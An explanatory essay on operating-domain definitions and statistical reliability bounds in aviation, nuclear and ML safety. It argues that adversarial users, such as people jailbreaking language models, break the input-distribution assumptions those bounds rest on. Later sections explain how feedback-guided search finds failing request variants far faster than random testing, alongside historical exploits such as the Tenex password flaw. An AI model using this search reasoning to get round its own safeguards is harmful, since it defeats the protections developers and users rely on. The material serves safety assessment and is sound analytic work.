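# Operating-domain definitions for AI systems with adversarial users

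## What a domain definition promises and what it assumes about inputs

A domain definition specifies the conditions or inputs that a safety claim about a system covers. Nobody can show that a car, an aircraft or a reactor is safe in every circumstance, so engineers state in advance which circumstances their claim covers, gather evidence for those, and claim nothing about the rest. The practice is long established in aviation and nuclear power, and engineers who build machine-learning systems have adopted it.

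Operating-domain definitions are harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, because some of their users want the model to fail. A person whose request for weapon-making instructions is refused can keep rewording it until something works. Inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse are called jailbreaks. Conditions such as snow, heavy traffic and worn valves are not chosen to make a system fail. Whether this difference undermines a safety claim depends on the kind of domain definition the claim uses. Some definitions only specify which conditions are allowed, while others also assume how often each condition will occur, and engineers often conflate the two.

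### Operational design domains

The best-known form of domain definition is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions that a system or component is designed to handle. The term comes from automated driving. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) lists road layout, speed limits and weather as typical contents. If a maker limits its self-driving car to divided highways in daylight without snow, a crash-free test record in those conditions supports the claim that the car can handle them, but it provides almost no evidence about how the car would perform on a village street in January.

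The same limits go into the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. McDermid and colleagues use a humanoid robot to show why the environment must be part of the argument. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can exert. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

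Aviation adopted the term later and defined its place in the design process more exactly. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the operational domain of the whole product, which covers all foreseeable conditions under which it must fulfil its missions. Designers then divide that domain among the product's subsystems and the machine-learning models inside them, and each part's share is its ODD. Engineers describe an ODD by listing parameters for conditions outside the aircraft (temperature, wind, the brightness of a camera image), operating quantities such as altitude and pitch, and the health of the system itself, such as whether it must keep working with a failed sensor.

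Their worked example is a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). Suppose a machine-learning component is used only during takeoff. Its ODD is then the corner of the envelope from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. If the developers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train a model, they can restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and up and have other parts of the component handle the lower altitudes.

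The example also includes two ways of getting the domain wrong. The first is to state too narrow a range. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so if nobody considered them, operators discover the error in service and the limit is raised to, say, Mach 0.5. This error can be detected because a reading of 0.45 lies outside the stated range. The second, omitting a parameter, is worse. The envelope does not include air temperature, but a given airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warmer air, so a reading well within the permitted range can still lead the model to a wrong output. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs novelty data and point out that monitoring during operation may never catch them, because if engineers could detect the relevant feature, they would already have made it a parameter.

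### A region, and a distribution over the region

To describe an ODD, Kaakai and colleagues ask for the parameters, the admissible range of each and, "when relevant", how often the values occur. The ranges mark out a region, in the sense that any combination of conditions is either in or out. The frequencies are a probability distribution over that region. Write $R$ for the region and $P$ for the distribution. The two support different claims:

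$$\text{for every } x \in R,\ \text{the system behaves safely on } x$$

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\text{the system fails on } x] \le q$$

Hardly any runways are as high as 14,000 feet, but a takeoff at that altitude is in the region just as much as one at 500 feet. A model that mishandled every takeoff above 13,000 feet would violate the claim about the region, but it could still satisfy a fairly strict claim about the distribution.

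It is easy to confuse the region a domain covers with the distribution of inputs within it. Kaakai and colleagues use the region to define edge cases and corner cases, as points where parameters reach the extremes of their ranges. But they use a distribution to define nominal data, the ordinary inputs on which a model has to perform as well in use as in training. These are points in the interior of "an ODD statistical distribution". Yet their flight-envelope example labels points as nominal by their position within the ranges, without giving any frequencies. This matters little for an aircraft, because most flying happens in the middle of the envelope.

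The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence of both kinds. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), it expects data sets to be complete and representative. A data set is complete if it has data from every part of the region, and representative if its distribution matches the one that occurs in use.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center require tests to cover the operating domain completely. Their test case is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They divide the range of each parameter into bins, treat every combination of bins as a cell, and remove cells that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. Each remaining cell must contain at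 least one executed test scenario, however unlikely the combination. With 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate and 60 for the time to closest approach, four of the five parameters already give more than six million cells. The team's test data had 1.97 million rows, too few to fill that grid even at one row per cell. Removing cells reduces the space to verify by roughly 60%.

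Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a cell is necessary to find a fault there but does not guarantee correct behaviour. One step of their method also still relies on the input distribution. Where parameters are statistically dependent, engineers may drop combinations of negligible probability if the certification authority agrees. That seems reasonable for encounters between aircraft, because nobody is deliberately steering two aircraft towards the combination that the software handles worst.

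### The operational profile and the zero-failure bound

Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs an operational profile. It gives the probability of each kind of input, or "demand", in real use. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from that profile.

Software can have such a probability, even though a program does not wear out, because it is uncertain which circumstances will make the program fail and when they will arise. A program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Some computer scientists used to argue that talk of a program's "reliability" was meaningless, but the field has since largely settled on this explanation, which *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues,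 2011) sets out.

It follows that a pfd is as much a fact about the inputs as about the program. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, sort demands into $m$ classes. Class $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and the system fails on a fraction $q_i$ of the demands in it, so that the pfd of the whole is

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i q_i .$$

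If a program always fails on one class of demand and never on any other, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) equals the share of demands in that class. The same code therefore has a pfd of $10^{-5}$ at a plant where the class makes up one demand in 100,000, and $10^{-2}$ at a plant where it makes up one in 100.

Testers rarely know the individual $q_i$. They can, however, draw $N$ demands from the profile, run them, and count failures. Suppose there are none. If the true pfd were $q$, the chance of $N$ independent successes would be $(1-q)^N$. The zero-failure bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance has shrunk to some small number $\alpha$:

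$$(1-q)^N = \alpha .$$

A system with a pfd higher than this $q$ would have had less than an $\alpha$ chance of passing all the tests, so the testers claim, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that the pfd is no higher than $q$. Solving for the number of tests gives $N = \ln\alpha / \ln(1-q)$, which is close to $\ln(1/\alpha)/q$ for small $q$. For a pfd of $10^{-3}$ at 99% confidence, $\ln 100$ is about 4.6, so $N$ is about 4,600. Bishop, Bloomfield and their co-authors give 4,602 failure-free demands.

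The number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to the target failure probability. Showing a pfd of $10^{-4}$ at the same confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests. Some flight-critical avionics must meet a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour, which by the same reasoning would take about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or half a million years, to show.

For modest claims, though, the method needs relatively few tests. The number doesn't depend on how many parameters the system has or how the program works inside. The same 4,600 tests are enough for five parameters or five hundred, while a grid of cells like the one for VerticalCAS grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This works because the method assumes that the tests and the later demands come from the same distribution. If they do, a weakness that 4,600 random tests are likely to miss will also seldom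 come up in use.

IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing of this kind and attaches conditions to it. For systems that act only on rare demands, Bishop and Povyakalo report five assumptions:

1. The test data have the same distribution as the demands during operation.
2. Test runs are statistically independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
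3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
4. There are more than 100 test cases.
5. No test case fails.

Nuclear protection systems are a nearly ideal fit. They monitor quantities like temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shut the reactor down, or "trip" it, when these leave the safe range. Each demand is a plant incident from a list the designers wrote beforehand. Operators normally reset the system after a trip, so the software starts every run from the same state, which makes the runs independent, as the standard requires. Failures are relatively easy to recognise because every simulated incident should end in a trip. The target pfd requires thousands of tests even if none fails. If one does, the developers correct the software and restart the count from zero.

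Matching the distribution takes more judgement. Testers have to run each type of incident in proportion to how often it occurs at the plant, and for rare incidents they have only estimates. Bishop and Povyakalo devote most of their paper to this problem and include a scale factor for how much a mismatch can worsen the bound. Still, these are only estimation errors, because a cooling pump breaks down at the same rate whether or not the protection software has a bug in its handling of broken pumps. The sampling assumption depends on this, since it requires inputs in use to come from the same distribution as the test inputs, whatever the system's weaknesses are.

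At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, statistical testing confirmed a decision that regulators had already made on other evidence, even though the assumptions behind the statistics were within reach. The station's computer-based primary protection system was originally required to have a pfd of $10^{-4}$. As Bishop, Bloomfield and their co-authors recount, nuclear experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the wider plant then found that $10^{-3}$ would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger claim could be made. The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative grounds, such as the quality of the production process and extensive analysis of the code. After the station was licensed, the protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support the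 $10^{-3}$ figure. If all 5,000 pass, the formula gives a little over 99% confidence in it.

### The same premise in machine learning

In machine learning, developers use the input distribution to build the system as well as to test it. In supervised learning, they fit a model to examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, and rely on the model to do about as well on new inputs. That reliance is statistically justified if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

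EASA examined the point in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight-control software. The first project's 2020 report dealt largely with how neural networks generalise from training data to new data. In the second, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, use the example of a neural network that spots other aircraft visually. They write that any performance guarantee on unseen data has "an essential prerequisite", which is that the inputs fit the distribution the developers identified from the requirements. Their safeguard is to monitor the system at runtime for inputs outside that distribution.

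EASA's concept paper turns the premise into tasks for the applicant, who must define the ODD, including ranges that depend on one another, and specify how the system will monitor the ODD in operation and detect out-of-distribution inputs. Recorded data should also be checked for drift, since real conditions may slowly move away from those captured in the training data.

The concept paper treats people as end users. The applicant lists them with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including assumptions about their training. Where relevant, the data should also reflect their diversity, such as the accents of people who speak to the system. An accent, like fog, is a source of variation that makes inputs harder, but speakers don't choose it to make the model fail. That is a fair assumption about pilots and air traffic controllers. The concept paper covers deliberate interference,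 such as poisoned training data, in separate security provisions.

These rules are still provisional. EASA states that Issue 02 is not definitive or detailed guidance. Rulemaking began in earnest on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment in which EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second notice, to extend the framework to the rules for individual branches of aviation, was due in 2026.

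EASA has drafted a successor to the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or no human (EASA, 2026). It set a deadline of 12 August 2026 for comments. EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September.

The matching industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing it through a joint committee as ARP6983 / ED-324. Kaakai and colleagues describe their account of ODDs as one of the standard's cornerstones. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting at the US aviation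 regulator. The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the standard as a draft and gives the same target for a separate report on information security.

### Writing an ODD for a general-purpose model

Developers of general-purpose models have a more basic difficulty in defining the operating conditions at all. McDermid and colleagues note that researchers working on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, typically study what a model can do, such as explain how to make a bomb, and pay less attention to any particular application.

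Car makers have some experience assessing a part before anyone has settled its use. The automotive standard ISO 26262 allows for this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found this kind of assessment difficult. Their example is a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one at each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back, and the analyst has to think through every arrangement. A language model can be used in many more arrangements than a motor.

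Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can assess the risks of a general multimodal model without an operational design domain (ODD), because the model has too many possible applications. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city roads, and aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, with no standard procedure for vehicles in general. Khlaaf would likewise assess an AI model's risks separately for each intended use. Even when the same risk appears in several uses, its source and consequences can differ. Each assessment uses an ODD with five basic categories, to which an organisation can add its own.

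| Category | What the assessor records | Examples from Khlaaf's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Human health, law, finance, journalism |
| Users and agents | The people involved, by role | End user, data subject, data labeller, human in the loop |
| Vector | The interface or component through which harm can arise | Training data, model parameters, programming interface |
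| Protected characteristics | Groups that harms may affect disproportionately | Age, disability, race, religion |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Computing power, data, staff, money |

Khlaaf's scheme is useful as a checklist because it makes developers name the use before claiming safety and includes people whom a test of model accuracy would overlook, such as those whose data went into training. However, it is much looser than a flight envelope. Most of its entries are categories with no natural order, so the coverage method of Stefani and colleagues, which works only for parameters that engineers can place on a scale, can't be applied to them. The scheme also does little to restrict inputs. An altimeter can recognise readings that fall outside a limit of 15,000 feet, but a tutoring service classed under "productivity and education" still has a text box where users can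 type a question about explosives as easily as one about algebra.

The scheme has no operational profile either. Khlaaf lists users by what they do: end users, model owners, labellers, and nine kinds of human in the loop. The taxonomy includes no figure for how likely an end user is to be hostile, or for how often hostile users will send particular inputs. It does cover attackers, since Khlaaf describes the vector category as an attack surface and includes cybersecurity risks under assets. However, Khlaaf holds that threat modelling is generally the wrong tool for measuring harms that a system causes to others.

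The missing figure matters in the assessment because Khlaaf scores each hazard by multiplying its severity by its probability. Khlaaf acknowledges that novel failures of machine-learning models are hard to quantify with the methods that work for control systems. An assessor could at least consult records of how often it rains or a sensor breaks. But when a user is looking for the model's weak points, the frequency of harmful inputs depends on where those points are and how hard they are to find.

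## What changes when users search for failures

In January 2015 Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, was helping to rewrite the annex of IEC 61508 on statistical testing. He wrote to a mailing list for system-safety engineers about an example from Rainer Faller, a piece of software with a hidden debug mode that a particular sequence of inputs switches on. The developer knows the sequence, but an engineer who wants to use the software in a new safety-related system may not. Ladkin asked whether that engineer could treat the software as a black box and accept it on its statistical record.

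Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, replied in the thread *Statistical Assessment of SW With Deliberate Unreliability for a SIL requirement* that such an analysis probably rests on assumptions that would be invalid in a hostile security environment (Thomas, 2015). Ladkin (2015) agreed. The analysis assumes that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones, so it is "moot" if people can skew the distribution and are expected to do so.

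Later that year Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, worked through the debug-mode case. Suppose the new owner's inputs match the historical distribution, except that the trigger sequence now turns up infrequently but not rarely. The software will fail as often as the sequence turns up, and no one could have predicted this from the statistics, even though the old and new distributions differ at only one point. Ladkin adds in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the sequence could keep the software out of action almost continually.

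Moving 1% of demands from one kind of input to another can raise the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by at most one percentage point, but that is a hundred times the whole allowance if the target is a pfd of $10^{-4}$. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, argues generally that because software is full of sharp choice points, nobody can alter a profile "a little bit" and expect behaviour to change only a little. Taken literally, that is too strong, since the size of the shift limits the increase in pfd.

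The extreme case is a user who only ever sends one input, on which the software fails. In the thread *Statistical Assessment of SW*, Ladkin (2015) pointed out that the probability of correct operation is then zero. Ladkin also complained that IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions without specifying which distribution of inputs they refer to.

### Three premises about the inputs

The zero-failure bound, which turns a run of clean random tests into a ceiling on the pfd, needs three things to be true of the inputs:

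1. The operational profile stays the same between testing and use.
2. The profile does not depend on where the system's weaknesses are.
3. Each input is independent of the ones before it.

A profile can change for reasons unrelated to weaknesses in the software. For example, if engineers move a protection system to a plant with older pumps, it will face more pump failures. They can estimate the new frequencies and redo the calculation. But when users are looking for weaknesses, a new estimate soon goes out of date, because fixing one weakness gives them a reason to look for another.

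*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes a bank fraud in which the usage profile moved towards a weakness. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could put someone else's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and empty the other account. He taught the trick to others, and after at least two criminal trials the bank moved to fully online processing. A tester could have sampled millions of genuine withdrawals without finding a card that combined one customer's account number with another's PIN, because such cards would hardly ever occur by accident. They became common because criminals had learned that the machines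 accepted them.

*The Notion of Security Risk*, another textbook chapter, breaks this kind of change into stages. Until someone has a way to trigger a vulnerability, the chance of harm stays at what the chapter calls its "in the wild" level, even if someone has already found the flaw. Once an exploit exists, people can sell it or give it away, and the chance of harm becomes much higher without any change in the software. In one example, a device that protects against electrical faults malfunctions about once a year. An intruder then makes it malfunction, and does so again the next day after the owner has reset or replaced it, so the rate rises to once a day.

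The chapter concludes that engineers shouldn't assign probabilities to attacks, since the rate depends on motives and opportunities that have little to do with engineering. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that the owner of the device can't use last year's rate of accidental malfunctions to estimate the rate of attacks. The owner could still count attacks and publish a rate.

Independence fails for a different reason, which is that the attacker remembers the last attempt and chooses the next wording accordingly. The model keeps no record of that attempt, because opening a new conversation is like resetting a reactor's protection software after a trip.

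### Relaxing independence

Independence is the only one of the three premises that statisticians have learned to do without. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let an assessor doubt independence and account for that doubt in the result. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor starts with beliefs about the pfd and updates them as test results come in. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few of those beliefs, such as the probability that the pfd is below the target, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with them.

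Their model uses two numbers. One is the pfd, $x$. The other, $\lambda$, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If $\lambda = x$, the tests are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures clump together and so do successes. The chance that a success is followed by a failure works out at $r = x(1-\lambda)/(1-x)$, so the system passes $n$ tests in a row with a probability of

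$$(1-x)(1-r)^{n-1}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, $r$ is zero and the number of tests no longer affects the result. A system with a pfd just above $10^{-4}$ then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

Salako and Zhao tried the method with a target pfd of $10^{-4}$ and three imaginary assessors, who began between 60% and 83% confident that the system met it. Each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and 5% to negative correlation. If they had assumed the tests were independent, their confidence would have climbed towards certainty as the system passed more tests without failure. Because they allowed for correlation, it rose more slowly, peaked, and then fell towards zero. After a very long perfect record, an assessor has to take seriously the possibility that the tests were unrepresentatively easy or that the failure detector was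 broken. Allowing for negative correlation made no noticeable difference.

The model fits one habit of attackers, since someone who has found an input that works will use it again, which means a $\lambda$ close to 1. But it uses a single $x$ for every demand, in testing and in use. Salako and Zhao say the model cannot express dependence that changes over time, for example after a software update. For an attacked system, $x$ might be tiny during testing, jump when somebody posts a working jailbreak, and drop again after a patch. The method lets an assessor doubt whether the draws are independent, but it still requires them to come from an operational profile that doesn't depend on the system's weaknesses.

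### How much a changed profile weakens the bound

Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how much a mismatch between test and use can cost. As before, $p_i$ is the share of class $i$ in use and $q_i$ is its failure rate. Suppose that testers run $n_i$ tests in class $i$ and see no failures anywhere. They cannot know the $q_i$, but they can set aside any combination of values that would have made a clean record too unlikely. What remains satisfies

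$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-q_i)^{n_i} \ge \alpha,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. Since $(1-q)^n$ is never more than $e^{-qn}$, every remaining combination also satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i q_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side works like a budget. Giving class $i$ a failure rate of $q_i$ uses up $n_i q_i$ of the budget and adds $p_i q_i$ to the pfd, so each unit spent on the class adds $p_i/n_i$. To find the worst pfd consistent with the tests, spend the whole budget on the class where that ratio is highest:

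$$\text{pfd} \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The worst class is therefore the one that is most common in use relative to how much testing it got. When the tests match the profile, $p_i/n_i$ is $1/N$ for every class, where $N$ is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the ordinary bound, $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$. When they don't match, the bound grows by the scale factor

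$$S = \max_i \frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}, \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{n_i}{N},$$

the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share of the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo also read $S$ as a discount on the evidence: with a scale factor of 50, a set of 3,000 tests is worth 60.

The example has 3,000 tests in five classes of 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500. Class 3 has only six tests because testers expect that kind of input in 0.2% of demands. If no test fails and use matches the tests, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most about $\ln(1/0.05)/3000 \approx 0.001$ at 95% confidence.

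Now suppose that the share of class 3 was misjudged by ten percentage points, so it makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, and class 5 falls from 50% to 40%. The scale factor is 0.102/0.002, or 51, and the formula gives a bound of 0.051. The exponential approximation makes this slightly pessimistic, and the exact bound is $0.102 \times (1 - 0.05^{1/6})$, about 0.040. The claim is 40 times weaker, although the software has not changed and all 3,000 tests still count as passes.

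Bishop and Povyakalo were considering estimation errors. But an attacker who discovers that the system is most likely to fail on class 3 can send only class 3 inputs, which raises that class's share to 100%.

| Share of class 3 in use | Scale factor $S$ | Bound from the formula | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as tested | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10.2% | 51 | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| 100% | 500 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

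The exact figure in the last row is $1 - 0.05^{1/6}$. The other 2,994 tests are now irrelevant, and six clean tests are consistent with a system that fails on almost two in five of the attacker's inputs. If the testers had skipped class 3, there would be no useful bound, because the failure rate in an untested class could be 1.

Even 0.39 is optimistic, because it assumes that the attacker picks the class and then draws from it at random, as the testers did. Class 3 may contain a single phrasing that always works, and the attacker can send that one every time. Dividing the class more finely doesn't help, because eventually each class contains only one input and nearly all the classes have no tests.

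Limiting how far users can raise the share of any class also limits the scale factor $S$. The theory of smooth adversaries builds on this kind of limit. It assumes that attackers cannot make any set of inputs more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under a reference distribution.

### Extra tests and the list of classes

Bishop and Povyakalo propose running extra tests in the rare classes. In their example, adding 300 tests to class 3, a tenth of the original total, limits the bound's growth to a factor of about 2.3 if the assumed share of any one class is ten percentage points too low. Class 1, with only 234 tests, is then the weak spot. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, restores the original bound.

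For rare plant incidents, the extra work can be small. Giving each of 50 very infrequent classes at least five tests adds no more than 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a pfd of $10^{-3}$ at 99% confidence. Bishop (2017), replying on the same mailing list as the Thomas exchange, calls these "padding" tests, which make the bound less sensitive to changes in the profile (in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*).

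Five tests protect only against a modest error, such as a rare class rising to about 0.1% of demands. If attackers raise that share to 100%, passing all five tests still allows a failure rate of up to 60% at the same confidence.

Full protection is possible if attackers can choose only the class. Bishop and Povyakalo give the number of tests needed when testers know nothing about a class's share except an upper limit $p_{\max}$:

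$$n_i = \frac{p_{\max}}{q_t}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $q_t$ is the target pfd. For an attacker, $p_{\max}$ is 1, so every class needs as many tests as a whole system would otherwise. The five-class example would take about 15,000 tests instead of 3,000, and 50 classes at 99% confidence would take 230,000. Such numbers are well within reach for software that runs quickly. The testers no longer need to know how often each class occurs.

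They do need to know what the classes are. Someone on the mailing list asked whether anyone could ever know a program's input profile, and Bishop answered that it is possible "in certain highly constrained situations". The example was nuclear protection, which has a list of plant incidents.

Ladkin thought an operating system was already too unconstrained. To treat its runs as independent, an assessor has to count everything between start-up and shutdown as one input, and such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice. Ladkin concluded that it looks nearly infeasible to show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones, although the annex recommends the approach particularly for operating systems. Long conversations with a language model also rarely repeat word for word, so testers have to group them by topic, language or style. A new jailbreak may depend on a feature that the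 testers didn't group by.

People can miss the features that matter even when they look for them. Ladkin recounts an assessment in which the developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. None of its functions needed a location, and the developers had tried to avoid any such dependency. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. The developers could easily have tested a "GPS unavailable" class, but they had no reason to list it.

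Neural networks give a further reason to distrust such lists. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that the operating domain people write down differs fundamentally from the one a network has learned. People describe roads, weather and signs, while the network processes arrays of numbers. In one of their examples, the object detector YOLOv5 labels street art on a building as a bus. The conditions that make driving harder for humans, such as fog and rain, may not be the ones that make an image hard for a network.

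Ryan and McDermid expect that a more detailed domain description, with more edge cases and more training data, will at best "plug a few more holes" and at worst give engineers false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find out which domain it has actually learned, then add system-level safeguards where that domain has gaps. They are unsure how feasible this is. Analysts would need a way to translate the network's internal representation into terms they can use, and retraining could change the learned domain, so that the analysis would have to be repeated.

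Their paper is about accidents, for which the gap matters in proportion to how often ordinary inputs fall into it. A detector that mistakes one particular mural for a bus may never pass that mural in service, but someone who wants to cause that error can paint the mural along its route.

### Sampling and searching

Random testing and attack also differ in how many tries they need to find a failure. Suppose users of an assistant make 30 yes/no choices in each request, such as whether to write formally, include a cover story, or use English. There are $2^{30}$ combinations, a little over a billion, and the assistant fails on exactly one.

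If every combination is equally likely in ordinary use, the pfd is just under $10^{-9}$. A set of 4,600 random tests will pass with probability above 99.999%, and the testers' conclusion that the pfd is below $10^{-3}$ will be correct by a wide margin. Someone trying combinations at random will need about a billion attempts to find the failure.

If each response reveals whether the last change helped, the attacker can start with any request, flip one choice at a time, and keep only the changes that help. After 30 flips, every choice is right. Adding another yes/no choice doubles the work of blind sampling but adds only one try to this search.

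The example is simpler than real systems, where choices can interact and feedback may be noisy or absent. A cover story, for instance, may help only in an informal request. If the assistant gives the same refusal to every combination that fails, the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt and has to guess. But even partial feedback helps a lot. An attacker who can settle 15 of the 30 choices from responses has 32,768 combinations left, which a short script could try.

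This kind of search defeated computer security long before language models. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes a flaw in Tenex, an operating system that checked passwords one character at a time. If the check reached a page of memory that the system had not assigned, Tenex reported the unassigned page instead of a wrong password. A guesser could place the first character at the end of one page, with an unassigned page after it, and try different characters until Tenex reported the unassigned page. That report meant that the first character was right and Tenex had gone on to look for the second. The guesser then shifted the password so that its second character was at the end of the page, and repeated the procedure.

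Each character could take 128 values, so a password of $n$ characters should have taken $128^n/2$ guesses on average. The trick reduced this to $64n$. For eight characters, that is 512 guesses instead of about 36 million billion. Tenex imposed a three-second delay after each wrong password to discourage guessing. These delays would have added up to over three billion years in a blind search, but less than half an hour with the trick.

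According to Lampson, the designers did not notice the flaw because the interface was more complex than it looked. Statistical testing would probably not have exposed it either, because every ordinary login and rejection worked correctly. The weakness was the information the system revealed over a series of attempts, which a test that draws each input independently never uses.

### Whether chance finds what attackers find

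Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, has argued that for very reliable systems the difference between accident and attack nearly disappears. He put this in terms of Murphy and Satan, a contrast that goes back to Anderson and Needham. Schneier explains in the foreword to *Security Engineering* that a program on Murphy's computer has to cope with random errors and mistakes, while Satan's computer is under the control of an intelligent opponent.

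In a mailing-list thread, *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, Driscoll (2016) wrote that once the required failure probability is about $10^{-7}$ or lower, "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan". Driscoll argued that nature will eventually produce the worst that a human adversary could do, so a system correctly designed for safety already covers the attacks that matter to safety. If the system is vulnerable to such an attack, its safety claims were invalid even without attackers. Driscoll allowed one exception, for coordinated attacks on independent components.

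Chris Johnson, then head of computing at the University of Glasgow, thought the exception was too narrow. He argued that attackers also plan, and repeatedly and systematically look for weaknesses, and that Murphy would have to be "very persistent and energetic" to do the same. Driscoll, who had seen one rare type of fault occur several times a minute, replied that Murphy can be. Johnson (2016) answered that attackers were regularly developing operations against critical infrastructure over months, using human and digital intelligence, and that chance alone would produce nothing like this. Neither gave figures on how often accidents reproduce attacks.

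*Murphy Was an Optimist* (Driscoll, 2010) collects faults that designers would have called impossible. In May 2008, while NASA was fuelling a space shuttle, one of its four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Within seconds the computers had split into three groups, and during troubleshooting all four disagreed. The computers were all working correctly, but a diode had cracked in a box that sent them messages. The cracked diode acted as a capacitor and distorted the signal, so some receivers could read the first bits of a message and others could not. The box sent the bad messages 25 times a second.

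Driscoll explains why designers fail to foresee such things. An engineer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, whereas the requirements allow only one failure in $10^7$ to $10^9$ hours. An engineer who has never seen something happen therefore has very weak evidence that it won't happen in a large fleet. This is a reason to be cautious about dismissing an attack as something that could not occur naturally.

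But even a large fleet encounters only a sample of the possible conditions. Over a billion hours, chance will turn up events with a probability of around one in a billion per hour, and a cracked diode is evidently that common. Specific inputs can be far rarer. A request with 100 yes/no choices, about as much information as 15 characters of plain text, has about $10^{30}$ variants. Trying a billion of them at random every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a thousandth. A searcher who gets useful feedback on each choice needs about a hundred tries.

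The inference from reliability to security is also flawed. A system with a pfd target of $10^{-7}$ can meet it while always failing on one particular input, if that input makes up less than one in ten million demands. Finding an exploit therefore does not show that the original claim about accidents was wrong. Driscoll's inference works better for the designs he recommends, which keep operating even if a faulty component sends different signals to different receivers. Engineers who build such a system claim that it tolerates every possible behaviour of the faulty component, so they do not need to estimate how probable each behaviour is.

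Anderson and Needham studied cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of two to five messages by which computers identify each other. A serious flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for 12 years, and one in another for 17. If ordinary use tested a system as thoroughly as an adversary does, errors in such small programs should have surfaced sooner. But experts took just as long to find the flaws, so a motivated search isn't always quick.

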